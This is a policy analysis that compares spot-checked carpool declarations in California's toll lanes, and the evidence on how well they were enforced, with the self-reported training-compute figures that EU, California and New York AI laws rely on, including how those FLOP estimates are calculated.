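# Spot-checked self-declaration in toll lanes as a model for verifying AI training compute

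## Self-declaration in toll lanes and in AI law

Under self-declaration, regulated people or firms report the facts that determine what they owe, and an authority checks some of the reports. Income tax works largely this way, as do California's high-occupancy toll (HOT) lanes, where carpools travel free or at a discount and other drivers pay a toll. Drivers declare the number of people in the car with a switch on a toll tag, and California Highway Patrol officers look into some of the cars to check.

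Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) now depend on self-declaration too. The European Union, California and New York place extra duties on developers of the most advanced AI models, which all three identify by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers calculate that amount themselves. A regulator that wants to know whether they are honest about it, but cannot examine every training run, may reasonably look to toll lanes, where a few officers use spot checks to police a very large number of declarations.

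### One trip through a toll lane

A FasTrak Flex tag lets drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area's express lanes (the local name for HOT lanes) declare how many people are in the car. The tag is a small radio transponder on the windscreen with a switch for one, two, or three or more occupants, which the driver sets before entering the lane. At the toll point, an antenna reads the tag's identity and switch position, and the toll system calculates the charge. A driver with the switch at 1 pays the full toll, while a driver with it at 2 or 3+ pays less or nothing, depending on the road's rules. The antenna does not detect how many people are in the car, so a solo driver can avoid the toll by moving the switch.

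Police officers check for drivers who overstate the number of people in the car. According to Bay Area FasTrak's *Enforcement in Express Lanes*, when a tag is set to 2 or 3+, the system alerts the Highway Patrol that the vehicle is using the lane as a carpool. The alert can be a light above the lane that shows the declared setting as the car passes under it, or a display inside the patrol car. The officer then looks through the windows. If there are too few people inside, the officer may pull the car over and write a citation, which costs the driver more than $400.

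Only the settings that lower the toll trigger the alert. A driver with two passengers who leaves the switch at 1 overpays, so officers don't need to check the car.

A driver might also avoid making any declaration by driving through without a tag. Roadside cameras photograph licence plates, and where the system detects no valid tag, the registered owner gets a notice in the post for the unpaid toll plus a penalty. Because machines register every car and catch those without a valid tag, officers only have to tell true carpool claims from false ones.

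That job is quick because the officer can compare the declaration with the number of people in the car as it passes, and a glance is usually enough. The officer can make a mistake if dark glass hides a passenger, a child is asleep in the back, or a dummy sits in the front seat. But the check requires no records and no help from the driver.

### Training compute and FLOP

The AI models these laws concern are long lists of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the model's output on a huge body of text, images or other data is right more often. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. One such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The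 George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the operations used to the distance a car has travelled, and the operations a chip can do per second to the car's speed. A developer can do the same number of operations with many chips in a few weeks or with fewer chips in a year.

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the American thresholds are 10^26. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need about a month to reach the EU threshold and more than nine months to reach the American ones.

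Legislators care how many multiplications a company has done because they worry about dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with making a biological weapon, and the count is a rough stand-in for them. Models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, in a fairly regular relationship that researchers call a scaling law. They also tend to be able to do more, though that relationship is less regular. Compute is useful as a stand-in because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model whose abilities could be tested.

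Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, list this as one of four advantages. The others are that compute tracks capability, that outsiders can in principle verify the figure, and that it rises with spending, so the duties fall on the developers with the most money. They would use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time. The threshold would not mark a fixed level of danger, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. The law-journal article cites research estimating that this gain is equivalent to doubling the training budget about every nine months, and concludes that a threshold should serve as a filter to identify models for closer scrutiny.

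Training compute is also becoming a worse stand-in for danger. Capability once came mainly from a single long "pre-training" run. Erben and colleagues point out that developers now get a growing part of it from other work, such as having one model write training data for another, or letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question. Some of that work clearly belongs in a count of training compute and some of it is arguable, which gives a developer near the threshold more room to choose a convenient number.

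*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists developer-reported training compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. For OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, it gives estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 2.1 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25. By these figures, DeepSeek-V3 is below the European threshold and the other three are above it, while all four are below the American one. The estimate for GPT-5 is within a factor of two of the American threshold. For a model that close, whether the law applies can depend on what the developer decides to count.

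### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk". In the European Commission's current text, *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider, which is the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must then tell the Commission, wherever it is based. *Article 52* of the same text requires it to do so within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of the company learning that it will.

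The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) show most clearly how this works in practice. They do not bind providers, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them. Suppose a company plans a model and estimates that training will take 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects the company to make that estimate before the large pre-training run begins, reasoning that companies allocate their chips well ahead and so can know how much compute they will use. The company then notifies the Commission, reporting the compute figure in FLOP to two significant figures and describing how it arrived at that number and any approximations it made.

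If the estimate is instead 8 × 10^24, the company files no notification. The Commission expects it to monitor its compute use during training and for the rest of the model's life, and to notify if the total is going to cross the threshold, but leaves the monitoring to the company. Article 52 requires information showing that a model has met the condition, but does not require such information from a company that believes its model has not. An honest developer at 8 × 10^24 and a dishonest one at 2 × 10^25 therefore look the same to the Commission, because neither has notified it.

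A second channel narrows this gap. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* obliges providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex XI*, the documentation must cover the computational resources used in training, "e.g. number of floating point operations", as well as training time and known or estimated energy consumption. This duty has a much lower threshold, because the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. The company at 8 × 10^24 FLOP should therefore have a compute figure on file, which the AI Office can ask to see.

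Some open-source models fall outside both channels. Article 53 exempts models from the documentation duty if they are released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless they pose systemic risk. A developer who puts such a model's training compute below 10^25 FLOP sends no notification and need not keep the Annex XI file. Because the exemption depends on the model being below that threshold, a developer who understated the figure, or never stated one, would also have no file that might show the model was above it.

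If the Commission discovers a model that the provider should have notified it about, it can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The extra duties apply from the time the model first met the condition, so a provider cannot lawfully delay them by failing to notify.

### What the American laws require

The American rules use the same unit but require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Rahman lists its main parts as transparency, incident reporting, a ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and penalties of up to $1 million. A covered developer must publish a report on its website when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million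 must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. No covered developer has to file its FLOP total. Developers compare their own totals with 10^26 to decide whether the law applies to them.

The state never asks developers for a compute figure, so a false one is hard to detect. The ban on misleading statements covers statements about risk, and a company that privately puts its training compute at 9 × 10^25 operations has made no statement to anyone. If the company is wrong and is in fact covered, it breaks the law by failing to publish what a covered developer must publish. To prove that, the state would first have to work out how much compute the company used.

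Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments to the original bill brought it close to California's law, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same $500 million revenue test for large developers. The act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It takes effect in January 2027. As in California, the compute total determines who is covered, and developers judge for themselves whether they have passed the threshold.

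The federal government once went further. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. A regulator could have compared that capacity with the declared runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no current American rule requires owners to report that capacity. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's description that October.

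| Rule | Compute threshold | What the developer hands over | Does the authority receive a training compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | 10^25 FLOP | Notification within two weeks | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | About 10^23 FLOP, as a rough test | Technical documentation | Only on request |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Public reports; incident reports to the state | No |
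| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Public framework; incident reports to the state | No |

### Who checks the figures

No government seems to check these figures routinely yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States under the 2023 order, and the United Kingdom, and found that all three relied on figures reported by developers. None had an independent technical means of verifying that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. The finding fits the EU best. The American order was no longer in force by then, and the British arrangement, in which the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, never depended on a compute threshold. Ansari does not discuss California or New York, but they are in a weaker position than the EU because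 they receive no figures to verify.

This is in tension with a common argument for compute thresholds. Erben and colleagues and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* both count verifiability by others as an advantage of compute. They may well be right that verification is possible, but legislators have adopted the threshold without building the means to verify compute, and the advantage is theoretical until someone does.

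Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's text, it can demand documents and information. It can also evaluate models, order changes, take a model off the market and impose fines. The Future of Life Institute's page on the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the rules for evaluations, in force since 10 August, which cover how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. These evaluations are of limited use for verifying training compute, because access to a finished model shows what it can do, and possibly how large it is, but not how many operations went into making it. To check that, the Commission would have to ask for records.

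The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their risk duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A further round went to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many safety incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Neither official mentioned training compute.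 The August questionnaires may still include a question about it, but there is no public sign that the Commission has tested a declared figure.

The same newsletter reports on an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others, including two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute use.

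A toll-lane patrol is one example of what that capacity might look like, though it differs from AI verification in some ways. A driver who cheats has to overstate the number of people in the car on a device that the toll system reads, whereas a developer can understate its compute, most easily by filing nothing. California has cameras to detect cars without a tag, but no AI regulator has a device that registers every large training run. An officer can check a car's occupants by looking through the window, while an inspector checking a compute figure would have to rely mostly on the developer's own records.

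An AI regulator, however, would have far fewer declarations to check. If a threshold picks out ten or twenty models, as Erben and colleagues would like, an inspectorate could examine a far larger share of the declarations than any highway patrol could, and could spend weeks on each. It is still unclear whether checking a sample, at a cost the regulator can afford, would be enough to make developers declare honestly.

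## What spot checks achieved in California's toll lanes

People who cite California's toll lanes as a success tend to rely on a drop in violations that nobody seems to have measured. Switchable transponders, which are tags with an occupancy switch, supposedly cut the violation rate from 20–25% to 10%. That figure began as a comparison between different roads, and later counts in Los Angeles found far more cheating than 10%. If a tag and a few patrol officers had reduced cheating that much, an AI regulator would have good reason to copy the scheme.

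### Where the 10% came from

In 2014 the Alameda County Transportation Commission, which runs toll lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, wanted to require a transponder in every carpool that used them. State law at the time let any car with two or more people use the lanes without one. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1811* (June 2014) sets out the arguments and includes figures from LA Metro, the transport authority for Los Angeles County, which already required switchable transponders in its lanes on Interstates 10 and 110. LA Metro reported a violation rate of 10–15% there, against 20–25% on other high-occupancy toll lanes.

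The two ranges describe different roads, but the analysts wrote that the rate went "from" the higher range "to" the lower one, which reads like a drop. Popular accounts have since described the difference as a fall over time and kept only the bottom of the lower range, so they report 10% after a reform instead of 10–15% on some roads.

The figure is weak even as a comparison, because roads differ in their tolls, traffic, number of officers and how many passengers a carpool needs, any of which could affect how many drivers cheat. The figure also came from an operator describing the results of its own policy. The analysts did not explain how LA Metro had measured the rate, or whether it was a share of all vehicles or only of those claiming to be carpools.

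There is a decent reason to think that requiring a tag helps. Where carpools need no tag, a solo driver can leave the tag at home and pass for a carpool, because a roadside camera that reads number plates cannot tell the two apart. LA Metro's *Impact of Allowing High Occupancy Vehicles (HOVs) to Use I-10 ExpressLanes* (2015) made this point in response to a board member's question about dropping the requirement at weekends. Where a tag is required, a solo driver can still cheat by setting its switch to carpool. The requirement might therefore reduce cheating, or it might mostly change how drivers cheat, and only a count of the people in the cars would show which.

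### A violation rate that left out false declarations

In the same 2015 document, LA Metro staff wrote that the violation rate had fallen from about 14% to 5% since the lanes opened in 2012, and credited education, marketing and the Highway Patrol. They also wrote that 5% was consistent with express lanes nationwide, which is hard to reconcile with the 20–25% that LA Metro had reported for other HOT lanes seventeen months earlier.

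The most likely explanation is a change of definition. LA Metro's *I-10 and I-110 Metro ExpressLanes “Pay-as-You-Use” Model* (2019) puts the rate at 4.1% of all trips and defines a violation trip as one made by a driver without a FasTrak account. That figure therefore excludes solo drivers who had an account and set the switch to 3+. The 2015 document gives no definition, but its 5% is consistent with a rate of 4.1% three years later, so it probably left out false declarations too.

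If so, the fall from 14% to 5% was real progress, but only in getting drivers to register. The equivalent in AI would be fewer developers filing nothing, which would be welcome but wouldn't show whether the filed figures were true.

### With a patrol car nearby and without one

Two figures from 2014 come closest to measuring the patrols' effect. The Los Angeles Times consumer column *Ask Laz* took them from a report by an LA Metro committee. On the 110, the violation rate was 11% when the Highway Patrol was nearby and 24% when it was not. The columnist reasonably questioned how anyone had worked out the rate when nobody was looking. He also didn't say what the rates were percentages of, though the most natural reading is a share of all vehicles in the lanes.

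The 11% falls within the range LA Metro gave the legislature for its own lanes, and the 24% falls within the range it gave for other operators' lanes. The 10–15% may therefore have been the rate when officers were present, and the 110 without officers may have been no better than the lanes it was supposed to outperform. One can't say more without knowing how LA Metro got any of these numbers.

If the two rates are comparable, a visible patrol seems to roughly halve cheating while it is there. This is plausible because a solo driver who sees a patrol car ahead can move the switch back to 1 or stay out of the lane. But the difference could have other causes. LA Metro's 2015 slides show officers enforcing occupancy only in the weekday rush hours. If the counts without officers came from other times of day, the two rates describe different drivers facing different tolls. Officers may also prefer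 to work where there is room to pull cars over, and those stretches may have had more or less cheating even without patrols.

The violation rates of 11% with an officer nearby and 24% without one don't show whether patrols have a lasting deterrent effect. Testing that would require counting violations after the officers had left, or comparing similar roads with heavy and light patrols over several months. The 24% rate is not encouraging, because officers had been working the 110 for more than a year and about a quarter of drivers still broke the rules when no officer was near. But the rate might have been higher without any enforcement, since drivers knew that there were patrols, and some who never saw one may have paid because of them. The difference between the two rates is the extra effect of having an officer close by, beyond whatever the general threat of a fine achieved.

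There is some evidence from Virginia that even heavy policing does little. Researchers there found that saturation enforcement, which means concentrating officers on a carpool lane, was not effective in reducing violation rates, according to *Implementation and Evaluation of Automated Vehicle Occupancy Verification* (Chan, Bu and colleagues, 2011), a University of California study of ways to check occupancy.

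### Counts from the overpasses

By 2017 LA Metro had tried a more direct method. Its workers stood on overpasses, counted the people in each vehicle and compared the number with the transponder setting. The Los Angeles Times' *Bad traffic in L.A.'s toll lanes?*, which covers the morning rush on the 110, reported that they found 25–30% of all drivers in the toll lanes were alone and not paying. That share had been fairly consistent for more than a year. Most of these drivers had a transponder and had switched it to a carpool setting. "We thought people would be more honest," said Kathleen McCune, an LA Metro executive.

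This is the best of the Los Angeles figures, because the workers compared each declaration with something the driver did not control. But a worker on an overpass can easily miss a child in the back seat, which makes an honest driver look like a cheat. Not every false setting was a lie, either. A parent might drive to work on Monday with the switch still at 3+ from a family outing. In LA Metro's 2018 customer survey, which drew 81,748 responses, only about 58% of respondents knew about the occupancy requirements, and about the same share knew that the FasTrak Flex was the tag with the switch.

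The 25–30% figure is reasonably comparable to the 24% from 2014, which covered the same road and probably used the same denominator. Cheating when officers were absent had not visibly declined in three years.

A looser comparison is with a survey of carpool lanes in the Bay Area, where drivers generally declare nothing beyond using the lane. According to CBS News' *Study Confirms Carpool Lane Cheating Rampant In Bay Area*, observers on overpasses at some 83 locations found too few passengers in 24% of vehicles in the morning and 19% in the evening. On these numbers, drivers with a switch to set were no more honest than drivers without one. This comparison deserves the same distrust as the 2014 one that made the transponders look good, because both compare different roads.

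One reason for the disappointing result may be that officers stopped so few cars. LA Metro's lanes carried over 42 million trips in the year to June 2018, and the Highway Patrol issued 7,437 citations and verbal warnings (LA Metro, 2025), or about one for every 5,600 trips. The number of tickets depends on how many officers are working as well as on how many drivers cheat, so it doesn't measure the violation rate. But even if only one trip in ten was falsely declared, drivers got away with more than 500 such trips for each stop. A $400 fine spread over that many trips comes to less than a dollar each, while tolls on the 110 could exceed $20.

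More patrols would have been expensive. In LA Metro's *Metro ExpressLanes California Highway Patrol (CHP) Enforcement Agreement* (2018), staff asked for up to $9.7 million for three years of enforcement. At the previous year's pace, that is more than $430 per citation or warning, though the officers were also there for safety. LA Metro had decided by 2017 to put its money into cameras instead.

### More than 40% in San Bernardino County

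The San Bernardino County Transportation Authority (SBCTA), which runs the toll lanes on Interstate 10 east of Los Angeles, reported the highest rate of false declarations. Its staff audited drivers with high-speed cameras and found that more than 40% of those who declared three or more occupants had fewer, according to SBCTA's *Board of Directors Metro Valley Study Session* (2026). Staff did not state how many cars they checked or when.

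The figures of 25–30% for 2017 and over 40% for 2026 do not establish that cheating rose, because San Bernardino's 2026 figure is a share of the drivers who claimed the discount and leaves out those who paid the full toll. SBCTA has not said what share of its traffic claims three or more occupants. On the nearby 91 Express Lanes, that share was 25% before cameras arrived, according to the Riverside County Transportation Commission's *Workshop Agenda* (2026). If San Bernardino's share were the same, 40% of claimants would be 10% of all vehicles.

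A rough conversion of the Los Angeles cheating rate to a share of carpool claims gives a result much like San Bernardino's. In LA Metro's 2018 figures, 56% of trips were carpools, presumably based on switch settings. If 25–30% of all drivers were cheating, about half of the carpool claims were false, or nearer 40% if drivers without a tag are excluded. The estimate could be well off, because the overpass counts covered the morning rush while the 56% covers all hours on two roads. But it gives no reason to think that drivers in one county are more honest than in the other.

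| Reported rate | Road and date | Share of what? | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15%, against 20–25% on other HOT lanes (Office of Senate Floor Analyses) | I-10 and I-110, Los Angeles, 2014 | Not stated | Not stated; operator's own figure |
| 11% with officers nearby, 24% without (Los Angeles Times) | I-110, 2014 | Not stated; probably all vehicles | Not stated |
| 14%, falling to 5% (LA Metro) | Los Angeles lanes, 2012–2015 | Not stated; probably all trips, counting only drivers without an account | Not stated |
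| 4.1% (LA Metro) | I-10 and I-110, year to June 2018 | All trips, counting only drivers without an account | Not stated |
| 25–30% (Los Angeles Times) | I-110, mornings, 2017 | All drivers in the lanes | Overpass counts against transponder settings |
| 24% morning, 19% evening (CBS News) | Bay Area carpool lanes, undated | All vehicles in the lanes | Overpass counts |
| Over 40% (SBCTA) | I-10, San Bernardino County, reported 2026 | Drivers declaring three or more occupants | High-speed cameras |

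The share of declared carpools that are cheating is the better measure of how far to trust a declaration. The share of all vehicles that are cheating is more useful to an operator who wants to know how much traffic the cheats add. For AI, the figure to ask for would be the share of developers declaring themselves below a compute threshold who are actually above it.

### The camera that could not find the driver

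Engineers had been trying for years to replace officers' visual checks with cameras. Chan and colleagues tested one on Interstate 15 in San Diego in July 2010. It shone infrared light of two wavelengths at the windscreen, and software combined the two images to pick out faces. The British manufacturer, Vehicle Occupancy Ltd, claimed that it counted occupants correctly 90% of the time.

For the main test, the researchers closed the lanes and sent cars past in groups of five to eight, each car carrying a known number of people in known seats. They recorded 552 passes and had usable data for 546. The camera got 23 of them right, or 4.2%. In 311 passes the software found no face and defaulted to one occupant, which the researchers counted as a failure. Reporting one occupant every time would have matched the true number in 60 passes, the ones with a lone driver. The camera detected the driver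 about a third of the time, and it detected two of the 208 people sitting directly behind the driver.

The researchers tested the camera well, though it performed poorly. They also ran it in ordinary traffic, where they could collect far more cases, but they had no effective way to find out how many people were in those cars. When they filled the cars themselves, they knew the number, and in two days they showed that the maker's 90% figure was far from true on that road.

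Later systems did better. The Spanish company Indra reported 88% accuracy in a Bay Area trial, according to ITS International's *Indra’s Davaq demos accurate high-occupancy ID in US trial* (2019), though this is again a vendor's account. LA Metro expected in 2017 to finish its own system within a year, but the *Occupancy Detection System* page of Metro ExpressLanes announced tests from June 2020. LA Metro planned to charge drivers the toll plus $8 for a wrong setting, but to send no notices during testing.

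### Riverside's cameras

On 4 August 2025, the Riverside County Transportation Commission began using cameras to bill drivers who claim the carpool discount without enough passengers. It calls the system the first of its kind in the country. On the commission's part of the 91 Express Lanes, drivers claim the discount by using a separate lane for cars with three or more people, so choosing that lane serves the same purpose as setting the switch. Carpools travel free, except at certain weekday hours eastbound, when they pay half the toll.

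*HOV Lane Compliance at Scale*, from the supplier Kapsch TrafficCom, describes the process. As a car passes, the system takes a set of infrared images, counts the occupants and gives the count a confidence score. It classifies the clear cases automatically and sends the rest to a trained reviewer, who can mark the car as compliant, in violation or undetectable. A car marked undetectable keeps its discount. The commission says its staff confirm every violation by eye before the driver is charged. According to 91 Express Lanes' *Occupancy Detection System* page, the driver then owes the full toll and a $5 "occupancy correction fee", which the operator takes from the FasTrak account. No officer has to stop the car, and the driver can dispute the charge online.

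Press reports have put the number of cheats at 25,000 a month. CBS News' *Riverside County installs cameras to catch carpool lane violators on 91 Freeway* attributes the figure to commission staff, and Hoodline's *91 Freeway Drivers See Toll Relief After Camera Crackdown* (2026) dates it to before the cameras were installed. The commission's numbers don't support that date. Its staff reported 114,766 violations that the cameras caught after the launch, from August to December 2025, with monthly totals between 21,070 and 25,205. The staff gave no count of false claims from before the launch, so their report can't be used to calculate how far the violation rate fell.

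The carpool lane's reported share of traffic fell from 25% to 21%, and it had 50,000 fewer trips in October 2025 than in October 2024. If most of those missing trips would have been false, the cameras deterred about twice as many false trips as they caught. This is much better evidence of deterrence than anything from the patrols because it compares the same road before and after. However, it is based on only five months of data, and some of the missing trips may have been honest carpools.

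Many drivers probably still cheat. If 50,000 trips are about 4% of monthly traffic, then some 260,000 trips a month still claim the discount, and the cameras catch about 9% of them. The audit in San Bernardino found that more than 40% of such claims were false. Drivers on the 91 may have become more honest now that they know about the cameras, but the commission's staff believe that many cheats get through, and report that many vehicles have obstructions that hide the back seat. The operator, however, tells drivers that the system can detect people in the back even through dark tinted windows.

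The camera's position also affects how many violations it catches. In the five months, it caught about 80,000 eastbound, where the equipment stands beside a two-foot shoulder, and about 35,000 westbound, where the shoulder is more than twelve feet wide. The staff attributed the difference to better lighting of the car's interior at close range, so the camera presumably missed many of the westbound cheats.

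The staff also tracked what people did after the system caught them. About 15% stopped using the express lanes, 23% moved to the ordinary toll lanes and paid, and 62% kept using the carpool lane. The staff did not report how many of the 62% were still cheating, so the figure does not prove that a $5 fee is too small. Some may have started bringing passengers, or may have had passengers on most days anyway.

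The Riverside County Transportation Commission collected about $771,000 in tolls from violators, an average of just under $7 per violation, plus a fee of $5 each time. The fee is so small that, at those averages, cheating still saves drivers money unless the cameras catch well over half of the false trips. Tolls and fees came to $1.36 million in five months, and staff now expect to recover the $5 million installation cost in 19 months instead of the 15 they had predicted. The system also costs money to run. In 2024 the commission considered a $7.8 million contract change to install, operate and maintain it.

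False accusations appear to be rare. Drivers disputed 709 of the charges, or 0.6%, and staff found that 34 of those were mistakes. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, since many people won't notice a $5 charge or bother to contest it. Human review and the rule that an unclear picture counts in the driver's favour should keep the number low, but they also let more cheats go uncharged.

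The commission mainly wanted to relieve the westbound rush hour, but in January 2026 its staff reported that congestion there had not improved. The peak toll was $24.30, and staff believed it would have to rise above $35 to clear the queue. By spring, David Knudsen, the commission's deputy executive director, was telling reporters that tolls were falling for everyone else as cheats left the lanes. Hoodline reports that drivers had noticed lower tolls outside the worst of the rush hour, which is compatible with the January findings. But neither Knudsen's remark nor the article includes toll figures, and tolls on the 91 change with demand, which varies for many reasons.

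### San Bernardino's trial

SBCTA is now testing the same idea. The agency announced in *New Technology Introduced on Interstate 10 Express Lanes* (April 2026) that its board had approved a four-month pilot on Interstate 10. It planned to spend no more than $150,000 in total to try a single-camera system from Invision, whose equipment Riverside uses, and a four-camera system from Indra. A permanent system would cost about $1 million to install at two sites and $450,000 a year to run. SBCTA does not appear to have published results yet.

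During the pilot, nobody gets a citation or a corrected toll, so drivers have little reason to change their behaviour. The cameras could therefore give San Bernardino a violation rate from before enforcement that is measured in the same way as the rate afterwards. Los Angeles and Riverside never published such a baseline. The accuracy of San Bernardino's figure will depend on the checking. Each contractor must audit at least 10,000 images from its own system, and SBCTA reviews the audits. These audits can show that the software miscounted the people in an image, but they can't detect passengers who aren't visible in it. To find those errors, SBCTA would have to send some of its own cars through the lanes, as the San Diego researchers did.

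## Defining the compute figure a developer must declare

Two honest engineers with the same records can reach different totals for training compute, either because they estimate in different ways or because they disagree about which work belongs to the model. A regulator has to settle how to estimate compute and which work to include before it can call a declared figure false. The researchers in the San Diego test didn't have this problem when they judged that the camera had miscounted, because they had put the people in the cars themselves and nobody argued about what counted as a person.

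### One training run, two estimates

The European Commission describes two methods in its guidelines. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N) by the seconds they ran (L), each chip's peak speed in operations per second (H), and the share of that peak the chips achieved, called utilisation (U):

C = N × L × H × U

The other method works from the model's design. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict the next token, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with P parameters and D training tokens, that gives:

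C ≈ 6 × P × D

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The model-based method gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The company used 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, for 30 days (2.592 million seconds), and its engineers estimate utilisation at 40%. The hardware method gives 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. Only the hardware estimate is above the EU threshold.

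The two estimates differ even though nobody has lied. If the true utilisation was nearer 35%, the lower estimate is right, and correcting the utilisation brings the higher one down to match it. If it was 40%, the chips did about 15% more arithmetic than the formula predicts, and the auditor has to find out what the extra arithmetic was. Developers often calculate some intermediate results twice to save memory, and the Commission lets them leave that repeated work out of the declared figure, but extra training steps would be harder to leave out.

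### Where the hardware estimate fails

Utilisation is the weakest input. In its worked examples, the Commission assumed 50% for two models because it had only their chip-hours. The invented run comes to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation and 9.8 × 10^24 at 38%. A company this close to the threshold could get under it by lowering its utilisation estimate by two percentage points, and few outsiders could dispute that estimate.

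The term "utilization" is also ambiguous. Monitoring software often uses it for the share of time that a chip was busy, which can be close to 100% while the chip does only 40% of the arithmetic it is capable of. An auditor who put that percentage into the formula would get 2.6 × 10^25 operations and might accuse an honest company of underreporting.

A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it uses. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak and then multiplied it by the 16-bit peak would report about half the true total.

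Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates and treat a large gap between them as a possible sign of non-compliance. This is good advice, but the comparison is useful only if the developer measured utilisation separately, for example with counters on the chips. Engineers commonly calculate utilisation by dividing 6 × P × D by the number of operations the chips could have performed at peak. A hardware estimate that uses this figure reduces to the model-based one, so the two will agree however wrong the parameter or token counts are.

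### Where the model-based estimate fails

The formula assumes a dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for any one token. With the active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the total Rahman lists. With all the parameters, it gives 6.0 × 10^25, which is eighteen times as much and well over the EU threshold.

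Miscounting tokens can cause an even larger error. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens of data, going through them 164 times. D should be the roughly 10 trillion tokens the model processed. Using the size of the dataset instead would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

The formula also omits the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission treats this computation as negligible if the model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it can take in at once, a test that practically every model passes. *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, instead compares the width of the model's layers, typically a number in the thousands, with a twelfth of the number of tokens. A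 model trained mainly on very long documents could fail this stricter test, and the formula would then understate its compute.

Reinforcement learning causes a bigger problem. The model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Suppose the company's model generates 6 trillion tokens of attempts and the company trains it on 1 trillion of them. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the training takes another 6 × 10^23. The model-based total rises from 9.0 × 10^24 to 1.08 × 10^25. If the company applies the formula only to the tokens it trained on, it gets 9.6 × 10^24 and stays below the threshold.

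The hardware method counts this work because the chips were running during it. But chips usually achieve a much lower share of their peak performance when generating text than when training on it, so the developer needs a separate utilisation figure for each stage.

### What the Commission counts

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For synthetic data, which is training data written by a model, this includes the compute used to generate samples that the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. The Commission doesn't mention reinforcement-learning attempts in this rule, but they are text that a model wrote for its own training, so the company above would struggle to justify leaving out the 5 trillion tokens it discarded.

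The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public data. That is a fair reason to exclude data found on the web, but the rule also seems to let a company publish its own synthetic data and then omit the compute used to generate it.

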